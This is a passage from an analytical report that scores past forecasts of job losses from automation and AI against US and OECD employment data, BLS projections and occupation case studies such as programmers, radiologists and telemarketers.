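Slower growth in risky jobs affected some of the people in them. Adjusted for age, workers' time with their current employer fell by about one month over the seven years for every 10 points of extra risk, with the largest falls among older workers. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. The employment rate of less educated people still kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their numbers fell each year.

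### From 2019 to 2024

Broady and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bankers Association, have the most recent employment data. Their data start in 2019 because the official US occupation codes changed after 2018. The high-risk group did better on average than the moderate-risk group, but one extreme occupation pulled up the high-risk group's average. Their figures for individual occupations are enough to calculate medians, which are less sensitive to extremes.

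| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

Low-risk occupations did best on every measure, but half of them shrank too, and a few fast growers such as prosthodontists account for most of their average gain. The high-risk group still did better than the moderate-risk group, the opposite of what was predicted. Pay didn't follow the predicted order either. Average wages rose by 26 percent in the high-risk group, 21 percent in the moderate-risk group and 22 percent in the low-risk group. If machines had been reducing demand for high-risk workers, their pay would probably have lagged. Broady and colleagues suggest that employers may have raised wages to fill unpleasant jobs, or that the workers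 who remained were more experienced.

These figures need more caution than the earlier ones because the five years include the pandemic, which closed workplaces for reasons unrelated to automation. Broady and colleagues do not try to separate the pandemic's effects from those of automation.

The 70 occupations are also far from a random sample. Broady and colleagues took them from a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot, in which Tomlinson and colleagues gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" for how much of its work Copilot could help with or do. Tomlinson and colleagues listed the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations, and 70 of those 80 had a match in Frey and Osborne's list. The sample therefore excludes occupations with scores in the middle, such as cashiers.

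### A Brier score for 36 high-risk occupations

The same figures can test automation risk if it is read as the chance that a job will disappear. A Brier score requires an event that either happens or doesn't, and the event used here is an occupation losing at least half its jobs between 2019 and 2024. Of the 36 high-risk occupations, only telemarketers lost that many, at 51 percent. Switchboard operators lost 47 percent.

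| Occupation | Automation risk | Lost half its jobs? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Roofers' helpers | 0.72 | 0 | 0.52 |
| The other 33 occupations | 0.70 to 0.99 | 0 | 26.00 in total |

The squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes add up to 27.44. Dividing by the 36 occupations gives a Brier score of 0.76, where lower is better. Predicting 0.5 for every occupation would have scored 0.25, and predicting the base rate of 1 in 36 would have scored 0.027.

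A forecaster would not have needed that base rate, which is known only in hindsight. Someone who guessed 10 percent for every occupation would have scored 0.032. Someone who saw that none of the 34 moderate-risk and low-risk occupations had lost half its jobs, and so guessed 0 for every occupation, would have scored 0.028.

This is a harsh test. Frey and Osborne could fairly object that they estimated the probability that jobs could be automated, not that they would be cut in these five years. The test also covers only high-risk jobs, so they get no credit for the jobs they correctly rated as safe.

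A more lenient test, which counts any fall in employment and includes all 70 occupations, partly answers the objection. Employment fell in 40 of the 70. The probabilities score 0.34 on this test, worse than predicting the base rate (about 0.24) or 0.5 (0.25) for every occupation. A predicted risk of 0.9 therefore did not mean anything close to a 90 percent chance of even a small fall in employment.

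### What unemployment records add

Counts of jobs can miss the people who lose them. An occupation may grow while employers replace some of its workers with others who know the new technology. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, looked for such losses in monthly records from every US state's unemployment insurance office between 2010 and 2020. For each broad occupation group, state and month, they calculated:

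unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

A person on benefits counts towards the occupation of their last job. Unemployment risk had little connection with employment. Its correlation with an occupational group's share of jobs in a state was −0.13, and among computing and mathematical workers in Nebraska, employment and unemployment risk rose together. This limits all the comparisons above, because workers in an occupation may be losing their jobs even when its total employment is steady or growing.

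Frank and colleagues then tested how well the published scores predict unemployment risk. The scores included older measures of routine work and computer use, the risks estimated by Frey and Osborne and by Arntz and colleagues, and newer scores for AI, robots and language models.

| Predictors | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities alone | 0.1% |
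| Arntz and colleagues' risks alone (the best single score) | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.8% |
| Baseline: education, skills, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| Baseline and all the scores | 75.5% |

Frey and Osborne's probabilities were almost useless for predicting later employment and unemployment. Arntz and colleagues' lower estimates did much better, but perhaps only because their equation used workers' education and income, which are both likely to be related to unemployment whether or not a machine can do the job.

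The scores did much better together than separately, adding about 18 percentage points to the baseline. Frank and colleagues think this is because each score captures a different kind of exposure. The scores do differ, since on average one explains only 11 percent of the variation in another. The two that agree most both come from Webb's study of patents, and each explains 49 percent of the variation in the other.

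The Chicago figures show a faint sign of the same thing. Among the 36 high-risk occupations, the median fall in employment was 7 percent for those with a high Copilot score and 2 percent for those with a low one. With so few occupations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Frank and colleagues accept that their study does not establish cause, but they interpret the extra 18 points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment. That interpretation is hard to justify from the fit alone. Building work is unstable for many reasons unrelated to robots, so a score that is high for building workers will predict unemployment whether or not robots cause it. The baseline controls for some of these differences through education and skills, but not for everything that makes some jobs less secure than others.

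The small number of occupation groups makes this worse. The benefit records use the broadest level of the US classification, which has 22 civilian groups. Each score describes an occupation and changes little, if at all, from month to month, so a weighted mix of a dozen scores can nearly reproduce each group's typical unemployment level, whatever its cause. Frank and colleagues report similar gains on data not used to fit the model. But if those data come from the same groups in other months or states, the model has already been fitted to each group's typical level.

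Two details of the results are also hard to explain by automation. In the full model, which includes the other scores, a higher Frey and Osborne probability goes with lower unemployment risk, the opposite of what their ranking implies. The scores overlap, which makes their individual weights unreliable, so this is not evidence that automation protects jobs. One of the other scores measures exposure to large language models, but the unemployment data end in 2020, before employers had much use for them, so any link between that score and unemployment in the 2010s was not due to these models replacing workers.

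The relationships also changed over time, so a model fitted to one decade may not help much in the next. The measure of computer use predicted unemployment increasingly well until 2016, then less well. By 2020, heavy computer users tended to have lower unemployment, perhaps because they could work from home.

### AI scores and the old bottlenecks

The newer AI scores were linked even less to job loss in the 2010s than the older automation risks were. *Artificial intelligence and employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2021) adapted the score by Felten, Raj and Seamans to 23 OECD countries. The most exposed workers were managers, chief executives, and professionals in business, science and engineering, while cleaners and food preparation assistants were among the least exposed. Exposure had no clear relationship with employment growth between 2012 and 2019.

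Among occupations with heavy computer use, however, employment grew faster in those more exposed to AI. Among occupations with little computer use, there was some evidence that average working hours grew less in those more exposed. Georgieff and Hyee suggest that workers with good digital skills can hand some tasks to AI and spend more time on valuable ones. They also cite 19th-century weaving as a case where automation increased employment. Machines came to do 98 percent of the tasks, but cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the number of weavers rose.

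Other studies that Hyee reviews also found no fall in employment. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2016 to 2018, 26 percent of the firms using AI said it had led them to employ more people, and under 10 percent said it had led them to employ fewer. Few firms used AI in those years, and Hyee warns that the evidence predates generative AI.

Generative AI also did not follow the order of automation that Frey and Osborne expected, in which creative and social work would come last. In the Microsoft study, Copilot was most applicable to writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service, and least applicable to manual work and running machinery. Writers and authors have an automation risk of 0.04 and one of the highest Copilot scores, 0.45, while cement masons have a risk of 0.94 and a Copilot score of 0.01. Of the 16 low-risk occupations that Broady and colleagues matched, 12 had high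 Copilot scores, compared with 15 of the 36 high-risk ones.

Copilot is a chatbot, so its low scores for manual jobs say nothing about robots. Broady and colleagues therefore look at progress on each of the three bottlenecks separately:

- On perception and manipulation, they describe a four-legged robot that plays badminton, and Atlas, a humanoid robot that recovers when it drops something and doesn't need separate training for each task.
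- On creative intelligence, they cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans, and an announcement by Spotify that most of its developers now review code written by AI instead of writing their own.
- On social intelligence, they cite a University of Geneva study in which several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence and humans about 56 percent.

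The evidence from software is the strongest because it concerns people's daily work at a real company. The robots are demonstrations, and a good score on a test about emotions is weak evidence that AI can calm an angry customer. Broady and colleagues say that AI may need further development before it can do jobs that depend heavily on emotional intelligence.

Frey and Osborne reconsidered the bottlenecks in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and became more cautious. They accepted that AI might replace people in many remote tasks. But they thought long-standing relationships and in-person work would stay with humans unless there were major breakthroughs, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*. They did not publish a new version of their 47 percent estimate. Meyer (2023) reported in *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology* that Frey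 said they did not expect the bottlenecks to "persist indefinitely", but that generative AI still needed a human in the loop.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Spotify's developers are still involved, but checking code is a different job from writing it and may need fewer people. By Frey and Osborne's argument about meeting in person, a salesperson who visits clients is much safer from automation than one who works by phone. The argument also means that social skill alone no longer protects workers as they thought it did in 2013, because so much social work happens through a screen.

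By 2024 this reversal had not shown up in the number of jobs. Employment in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores grew about 4 percent from 2019 to 2024, to 8.6 million, although it dipped slightly in the final year. Employment in the occupations with the lowest scores fell about 1 percent. ChatGPT had been available only since November 2022, so employers had had little time to reorganise their work around it.

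### The window to 2033

Automation risk weakly predicted which occupations would do worse. The relationship was stronger in the OECD data than in the US data, and the one study that checked found it was mostly due to routine work. The risk estimates were far off as a guide to how many jobs would be lost. Coelli and Borland's growth rates imply that high-risk occupations fell from 48.3 percent of US employment in 2013 to about 47.5 percent in 2018. At that pace, the share would still be about 45 percent in 2033.

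The best defence of Frey and Osborne's forecast is that the twenty years are not over. Their working paper is dated September 17, 2013, so its period of "perhaps a decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033. None of the follow-up studies has data from after 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Employment in high-risk occupations could still fall steeply by 2033.

This defence also makes the forecast harder to test. Frey and Osborne never committed to 2033, so a miss by that year would not refute them, and large job losses before then would not necessarily prove them right. If the losses fall mainly on writers and editors, while roofers and cement masons keep their jobs, the total might come close to 47 percent even though the predicted ranking was reversed.

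## What happened to the occupations named as most at risk

Writers who warn about automation usually give examples of occupations at risk, such as truck drivers, translators and radiologists. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel collected 27 such occupations from four widely cited works and tracked their employment from 1999. The works were Frey and Osborne's paper, a McKinsey Global Institute report, and two books, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* and Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*. Because believers in rapid automation picked these examples themselves, large job losses should be easier to find among them than in other occupations.

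Together, these occupations grew from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, and their share of all US jobs stayed at about 21 percent. Handel thought robots and AI were the main technological threat to ten of them, including truck drivers, cleaners and fast food workers. Employment in those ten grew by 13.9 percent, about twice as fast as employment overall. Older technology such as office software and online shopping had already affected the other 17, where employment grew by only 2.7 percent.

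Handel compares these figures with a 47 percent fall in jobs over twenty years, or about 27 percent per decade, which is a stronger forecast than Frey and Osborne made. The comparison still gives a useful base rate. Of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, about 15 percent shrank by at least 25 percent per decade, and those occupations held 9 percent of jobs at the start.

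### Official projections as a rival forecast

BLS regularly projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Its economists project the labour force and the economy, then jobs in each industry, then each occupation's share of those jobs. In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS describes the results as what would happen under stated assumptions, not as forecasts, but students and governments use them as forecasts anyway. Unlike Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the projections give a number of jobs for a specific year.

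Handel's figures show how the projections for 2008 to 2018 turned out. The table lists 13 of the 27 occupations and their growth in the previous decade.

| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Projected change 2008–18 | Actual change 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Personal financial advisers | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% |
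| Fast food and counter workers | +35.1% | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Freight and stock movers | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Paralegals | +40.3% | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5% | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Cashiers | +8.8% | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Surgeons | −8.0% | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
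| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All occupations | +10.5% | +10.1% | +6.6% |

BLS projected that the 27 occupations would have 33.6 million jobs in 2018, and they had 33.5 million. The total was this close partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The ten occupations threatened mainly by robots and AI had about 690,000 more jobs than projected, and the other 17 had about 790,000 fewer.

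BLS did much less well on single occupations. Handel gives both a projection and an outcome for 26 of the 27, and the projections missed by an average of 14.7 percentage points. The research behind them helped, but not by much. Assuming no change in any of these occupations would have produced an average miss of 16.2 points, and assuming that each grew by the 10.1 percent BLS expected for all jobs would have produced one of 18.4.

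BLS's largest errors were mostly for occupations that shrank sharply. Five of the occupations lost more than a fifth of their jobs: telemarketers, programmers, surgeons, journalists and ticket agents. BLS had projected much smaller losses for three of them and growth for the other two. All five had shrunk between 1999 and 2009. Projecting that each would keep shrinking at the same rate would have been off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 35 for BLS. This comparison benefits from hindsight because it includes only occupations that kept shrinking. Across all 26 occupations, the same method does worse than BLS, largely because the number of interpreters had almost tripled in the earlier decade. The 1999 to 2009 figures also exclude the self-employed.

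Handel concludes that this record gives no reason to think BLS systematically underestimates job losses. That conclusion is fair for the total but hard to accept for the occupations that declined most. Frey and Osborne had complained that BLS projections lag behind technology, and the steep declines partly support that complaint, although technology did not cause all of them. For example, Handel thinks surgical robots probably had nothing to do with the fall in the number of surgeons.

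The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is deliberately cautious about new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it explains that it assumes technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for new technology only where there is convincing evidence. In its 2024–34 projections, BLS defends this approach by arguing that technology usually takes longer to displace workers than technologists expect. The approach protects its projections from exaggerated claims about AI, but BLS accepts that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than before.

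### Employment since 2018

Handel also reported the projections for 2019 to 2029, which can be checked halfway using BLS's employment figures for 2024.

| Occupation | Projected change 2019–29 | Actual change 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | +1.5% | +10% |
| Paralegals | +10.4% | +11% |
| Interpreters and translators | +20.0% | −3% |
| Customer service representatives | −2.0% | −7% |

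Interpreters and customer service representatives, the two occupations doing worse than projected, both work mainly with language. Their shortfall is consistent with language models starting to replace some of their work, and BLS believes that better AI translation is already reducing demand for interpreters. But offshoring also affects customer service, and the pandemic, which fell in the middle of the period, may also have contributed.

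The most recent counts come from BLS's survey of employers, published in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). They leave out the self-employed, so they should be compared with Handel's 2009 figures from the same survey. The 2025 figure for truck drivers is from Wagedex, a website that republishes BLS data.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2009 | Jobs in May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers | 149,500 | 266,800 | +78% |
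| Paralegals | 246,800 | 392,880 | +59% |
| Lawyers | 556,800 | 754,500 | +36% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,550,900 | 2,062,040 | +33% |
| Interpreters and translators | 40,000 | 52,060 | +30% |
| Tax preparers | 61,100 | 76,480 | +25% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,186,700 | 3.9 million | +22% |
| Public relations specialists | 242,700 | 283,380 | +17% |
| Retail salespersons | 4,209,500 | 3.9 million | −7% |
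| Loan officers | 298,200 | 274,330 | −8% |
| Journalists | 52,000 | 39,250 | −25% |
| Computer programmers | 367,900 | 92,230 | −75% |
| All occupations | 130.6 million | 155.5 million | +19% |

Seven of these twelve occupations grew faster than total employment. The comparison makes their growth look slightly better than it was, because 2009 was a recession year. BLS has also revised its occupation codes since then, so small differences mean little.

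Recent data show some signs of weakness. Total employment rose by 0.8 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, but employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs. A one-percentage-point gap over one year is small, but it was the second year of heavy losses for several of these occupations.

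### Where the programmers went

Much of the decline in computer programmers may be a change of job title, even though they look like the clearest case of automation in the table. BLS counts programmers, who mainly write code, separately from software developers, who also design the software. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of programmers fell from 426,700 to 250,300, while the number of developers (whom BLS earlier called software engineers) rose from 909,600 to 1,365,500.

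In 2018 there were 164,000 fewer programmers and 161,000 more developers than BLS had projected. BLS had projected 1,619,300 jobs for the two occupations combined, and the actual number was 1,615,800. A shift from one job title to the other could explain nearly all of BLS's error on programmers.

That is an upper limit, because the totals would be the same if employers had cut programming jobs and separately hired more developers than expected. Reclassification alone seems unlikely to explain the decline, because Handel removed occupations from his list of the largest declines when he knew or believed that changes in how jobs were classified had caused them, and he kept programmers on it. He reports that researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributed most of the further decline they expected after 2019 to offshoring. For its 2024–34 projections, the BLS gives two other reasons,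 that software is automating part of the work and that workers in other computer occupations are taking over programming tasks. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

In May 2025 programmers earned an average of $105,170 and developers $148,100, which also suggests that the two titles are not interchangeable. Perhaps the more skilled programmers became developers, leaving narrower jobs under the old title. The two occupations together had about 1.78 million jobs in May 2025, 43 percent more than in 2009, so the fall in programmers, though real, is not evidence that the United States needed fewer people to make software.

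### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

Katie Chockley and Ezekiel Emanuel, like Geoffrey Hinton, predicted trouble for radiologists in 2016. In a paper that Handel quotes, published in a leading radiology journal, they warned that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". They expected machine learning to become a powerful force in the field within 5 to 10 years, about the same time frame as Hinton's.

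American Medical Association figures show 36,493 radiologists mainly treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Growth had been much faster before 2013. Radiologists' share of all physicians also fell, from 4.55 percent in 2010 to 4.26 percent in 2019. The slowdown is not clear evidence that AI was already holding the profession back, because it began before Hinton spoke. Handel also points to other influences on demand and supply, including what insurers pay for scans and how many radiologists retire.

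Radiology kept growing as a profession even with more than a thousand authorised AI devices for the field, and pay does not suggest weak demand either. Radiologists earned an average of $381,530 in May 2025, 38 percent more than the average physician, according to BLS. One year's figure is not enough to tell whether AI has slowed the growth of their earnings. BLS also counted only 26,770 employed radiologists that month, far fewer than the medical association counts, so figures from the two sources cannot be combined into a reliable trend.

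BLS expects AI to make radiologists more efficient but thinks rising demand for healthcare will outweigh this. It projects 2.7 percent more radiologist jobs by 2034, a little below the 3.1 percent growth it expects for all jobs and well below the 7.2 percent for healthcare practitioners in general.

Hinton conceded that he was wrong about timing before the longer of his two time limits, ten years, ran out in late 2026. Following his advice to stop training radiologists would have left hospitals with fewer doctors as demand was rising.

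### Truck, taxi and ride-hail drivers

The United States had 1.80 million heavy truck drivers in 2008, 1.96 million in 2018 and 2.24 million in 2024, including the self-employed. In *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, BLS projects another 4 percent growth by 2034. These figures are weak evidence of what happens to drivers when trucks can drive themselves, because driverless trucks still carry only a tiny part of US freight. The forecasts of mass job losses failed here because the technology did not arrive on time.

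Some of those forecasts also overcounted the drivers at risk. Handel found estimates that self-driving trucks threatened three million or more drivers, but that number included drivers who also sell goods. His figure for heavy truck drivers alone was 1.7 million, and some of them drive cement mixers or other vehicles that rarely make the long motorway trips best suited to automation. Drivers also secure loads, inspect trailers and report mechanical problems, and someone would still have to do that work.

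The BLS employer survey is a poor guide to employment among taxi and ride-hail drivers because it leaves out the self-employed, who include most ride-hail drivers. A taxi driver who switches to a ride-hail app can therefore disappear from the survey while doing much the same work, which would look like a job lost to technology. BLS projects that employment of motor vehicle operators, a group that also includes bus, truck and delivery drivers, will grow 5 percent by 2034.

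### Why automating tasks often left jobs standing

In several of Handel's cases, machines took over little of the work. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers suggested that fast food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by about 2030. But employment in fast food and counter work grew by almost 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002, and vacuuming takes up a significant part of a cleaner's day, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent over the same decade.

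Where machines do take over tasks, the effect on jobs depends on how much work is left and how much more of the product people buy. If a machine removes a share s of the labour needed for each unit of output, employment stays the same only if output grows by

s / (1 − s)

If a machine removes a quarter of the labour needed to produce each unit, output must grow by a third to keep the same number of workers employed. If it removes half, output must double, and if it removes 90 percent, output must grow to ten times its original level. These figures assume that hours per worker stay the same and that workers get no new tasks. They help explain why jobs often survive partial automation but rarely survive the automation of nearly all their tasks.

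Automation can lower prices and lead people to buy more, as it did with 19th-century cloth. Handel suggests that automated investment advice may have attracted customers who couldn't have afforded a human adviser. Software offering such advice has existed since the early 2000s, and the number of human advisers grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Warehouse robots may also have made online shopping cheaper. BLS had expected a slight fall in jobs moving freight and stock, but online shopping expanded and the occupation added 637,000 jobs.

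The growth in demand is well documented, but there is little evidence that automation caused it. More people needed financial advice because more of them were planning for retirement, and online shopping would have grown without robots. Demand that rises for other reasons protects jobs only as long as it outpaces automation. Handel describes warehouse employment as a possible race between the two.

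**Moving to other tasks.** Lawyers were often named as at risk because software can search huge numbers of documents for evidence. But Handel cites research by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who found that lawyers spent only about 4 percent of their billed hours on document review. Even if software did all of it, about 4 percent more legal work would keep employment level, and the number of lawyers grew by 8.5 percent between 2008 and 2018. Paralegals have been taking on work from legal secretaries and junior lawyers. Job counts don't measure how often workers change tasks this way, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of particular occupations.

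Exposure scores can miss this because they usually treat tasks as separate. In August 2026, BLS published its own categories of AI exposure, which combine five outside scores. It warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that none of the five accounts for bottlenecks or other links between tasks. For example, a machine that reads a scan faster does not shorten the conversation in which a radiologist and a surgeon decide what to do.

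One job title can cover varied work. Only about a fifth of stockers and order fillers work in the warehousing industry, where robots are most common. The rest work in places such as shops, where the same machines may be of little use. Similarly, tax software can replace an accountant who mainly prepares returns without affecting one who does other kinds of accounting.

Some forecasts predict more job losses than the occupation has workers. Handel found a claim that one tax program had put the jobs of "hundreds of thousands" of tax preparers at risk, although official figures never show 100,000 people in that occupation. The count is uncertain because the work is seasonal. Employment in the tax preparation industry, which includes other staff, rose from 163,000 in February 2001 to 238,000 in February 2009, then fell to 167,000 by February 2019. Tax software was on sale throughout, so it may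 have taken many years to reduce employment, or the fall may have another cause.

### Telemarketers and switchboard operators

Few of these protections helped telemarketers or switchboard operators. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of telemarketers fell from 485,650 to 164,160, and the number of switchboard operators fell from 248,570 to 71,600. Each occupation lost about half its remaining jobs between 2019 and 2024. BLS had projected that telemarketer jobs would fall by only 14 percent from 2019 to 2029.

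Switchboard operators fit the usual story of automation. Connecting calls was most of the job, so once phone systems could do it, operators had little other work to move to. Lower costs probably didn't create enough demand to save their jobs, because companies don't need many more calls connected when each one costs less. Wagedex's *Career Outlook & Job Growth*, which copies BLS projections, lists a further fall of 26 percent in switchboard operators between 2024 and 2034. Word processors and typists were in a similar position, and their numbers fell by 80 percent between 1999 and 2018.

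The decline in telemarketing jobs is weaker evidence of automation than it appears. Handel reports that BLS researchers attributed most of the earlier decline to "do not call" registries and caller ID. Later, companies moved their advertising online. With fewer people answering sales calls, telemarketers would have lost jobs even if no machine could make the calls.

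## Forecasts of total jobs lost and created

Between 2015 and 2020, several organisations forecast how many jobs technology would remove and create across a whole country or the world. This is much harder than establishing why one small occupation, such as telemarketing, lost its jobs, which is already difficult. The best-known series began with *The Future of Jobs* (2016), published by the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting. Forrester and Gartner, two firms that sell technology research to businesses, published rival totals. Unlike the 47 percent figure, most of these totals were for a specific date, and most of those dates have passed.

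### The World Economic Forum's surveys

In the first half of 2015, the Forum surveyed personnel chiefs and other executives at 371 companies with 13.5 million employees. It concluded that current trends "could lead to" a net loss of 5.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020 across 15 economies and regions, with 7.1 million lost and 2 million gained.

Readers can reproduce the Forum's calculation from its published figures. For each group of occupations, the Forum multiplied the percentage change that employers expected by the number of people doing such work. Employers expected office and administrative jobs, held by 96.9 million people, to fall by 4.91 percent, a loss of 4.76 million. The 7.1 million is the sum of the expected falls in six shrinking groups. Employers also allowed for ageing populations, climate change and political instability, so the total is not a count of people replaced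 by machines.

The Forum's total excluded China, which had 770 million workers but no comparable data. Seven of the 19 occupation groups, including farming, transport and healthcare practitioners, contributed nothing to the total, and the other 12 covered fewer than half of the workers outside China. The net loss also depended on the weighting. The same employers expected employment to grow in eight of their nine industries, but the total gave great weight to office work, where they expected the steepest fall.

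The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) was instead based on a survey of executives at 313 companies, who estimated what share of their staff worked in declining and emerging roles, and what those shares would be in 2022. Their answers implied 0.98 million fewer jobs in declining roles and 1.74 million more in emerging ones among the 15 million workers covered. The Forum scaled these results up to all large firms outside agriculture, so each job in the sample represented about 76 worldwide. One of its estimates was that 75 million jobs "may be displaced" and 133 million new roles "may emerge". The Forum's press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), presented the forecast less tentatively, with 58 million net new jobs in its headline.

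Two years later the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* forecast 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created by 2025 across 26 economies. But the employers whose answers were used for these totals expected slightly more losses than gains, with redundant roles falling by 6.4 percentage points as a share of their workforce and emerging roles rising by 5.7. The Forum probably applied these shares to a growing workforce, as it had in 2018. If total employment grew by about 7 percent over the five years, the shares would produce roughly the published ratio of gains to losses. The net gain of 12 million would then come from expected workforce growth rather than from employers' answers about technology.

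One of the Forum's forecasts clearly failed, though it concerned tasks rather than jobs. In 2018, when machines did 29 percent of work tasks, it forecast that they would do more of those tasks than humans by 2025. In 2020, it still expected an equal split by 2025. Employers surveyed for its 2025 report estimated that 22 percent of tasks were done mainly by technology, 47 percent mainly by people, and the rest by both together.

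### Forrester and Gartner

In 2015 Forrester complained, with some justification, that the most alarming forecasts gave the vaguest dates. Its own forecast, in *Robots Won’t Steal All The Jobs*, was that automation would eliminate 16 percent of US jobs by 2025 and create jobs equal to 9 percent, a net loss of 7 percent. Forrester's *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025* repeated the percentages but put the new jobs at 8.9 million, which is closer to 6 percent of US jobs than to 9.

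More forecasts followed almost every year. In 2016 Forrester expected machines to replace 6 percent of US jobs by 2021, according to The Next Web's *Robots will ‘steal’ six percent of US jobs by 2021, report suggests* (2016). TechCentral.ie's *AI and robotics could replace 6% of US jobs by 2021* (2016) reported the figure as "up to 6%", which even a very small loss would satisfy. Forrester also predicted that a "disruptive tidal wave will begin" by 2021, which could be true even if few jobs had been lost by then.

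Forrester's *Predictions 2018* forecast that automation would eliminate 9 percent of US jobs that year and create 2 percent. *Predictions 2019* raised the figures to 10 percent lost and 3 percent created. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Forrester's longer one, that automation would displace 17 percent of jobs, or 24.7 million, over the decade to 2027, because the losses for 2018 and 2019 alone add up to more than that. The annual figures may have been running totals from some earlier year, but Forrester worded them as events of 2018 and 2019. *Predictions 2018* also forecast that software bots would replace "and/or" assist 571,000 office and sales workers, about 0.4 percent of US jobs, which leaves most of the 9 percent unexplained.

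Gartner's numbers were far smaller. It forecast that AI would create 768,000 jobs and eliminate 943,000 in 2018, according to EMSNow's *Gartner Advises Business and IT Leaders to Influence the Long-Term Direction*. Gartner's *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017) forecast that the balance would turn positive in 2020, with 2.3 million jobs created and 1.8 million eliminated, and reach "two million net-new jobs in 2025". The release does not specify a country or describe a method. If the forecast was global, a net gain of half a million jobs among more than three billion workers is too small for any employment count to detect.

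### How the totals turned out

The US outcomes below come from official employment counts. The BLS survey of employers found about 137.9 million jobs in May 2015 and 155.5 million in May 2025.

| Forecast | Wording and coverage | Basis | Nearest outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2015 | 16% of US jobs "will" disappear by 2025, 9% created | Analysts' forecast | US jobs up about 13% | Net loss wrong; gross loss cannot be scored |
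| World Economic Forum, 2016 | Trends "could" cost 7.1m jobs and add 2m by 2020, 15 economies | Survey of 371 employers, scaled up | Pandemic job losses in 2020 | Cannot be scored |
| The Next Web on Forrester, 2016 | 6% of US jobs replaced by 2021 | Analysts' forecast | Pandemic, then partial recovery | Cannot be scored |
| Forrester, for 2018 | 9% of US jobs eliminated, 2% created | Analysts' forecast | US jobs up about 1.5% | Wrong |
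| Forrester, for 2019 | 10% of US jobs lost, 3% created | Analysts' forecast | US jobs up about 1.5% | Wrong |
| EMSNow on Gartner, for 2018 | AI eliminates 943,000 jobs, creates 768,000 | Analysts' forecast | No matching count | Cannot be scored |
| Gartner, for 2020 and 2025 | AI creates 2.3m jobs and eliminates 1.8m in 2020; 2m net new in 2025 | Analysts' forecast | No matching count | Cannot be scored |
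| World Economic Forum, 2018 | 75m jobs "may" go and 133m emerge by 2022, large firms worldwide | Survey of 313 employers, scaled up | No matching count; pandemic | Cannot be scored |
| World Economic Forum, 2020 | 85m jobs "may" go and 97m emerge by 2025, 26 economies | Employer survey, scaled up | No matching count; rebound from pandemic | Cannot be scored |

None of the nine forecasts is rated "right". The two annual Forrester forecasts are the clearest failures, because a net loss of 7 percent in one year would have been about 10 million jobs. The United States lost 8.7 million jobs in the whole Great Recession, according to Forrester's newest forecast, *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. Forrester did warn in its 2019 predictions that the losses might not raise the unemployment rate, since people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But the number of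 jobs would still have fallen, when in fact it rose.

### Why gross displacement can rarely be scored

Forrester's 2015 forecast of a 7 percent loss of US jobs shows the difference between a net figure and a gross one. If the 7 percent is read as a fall in total employment, about 128 million jobs would have remained in 2025, but BLS counted over 27 million more.

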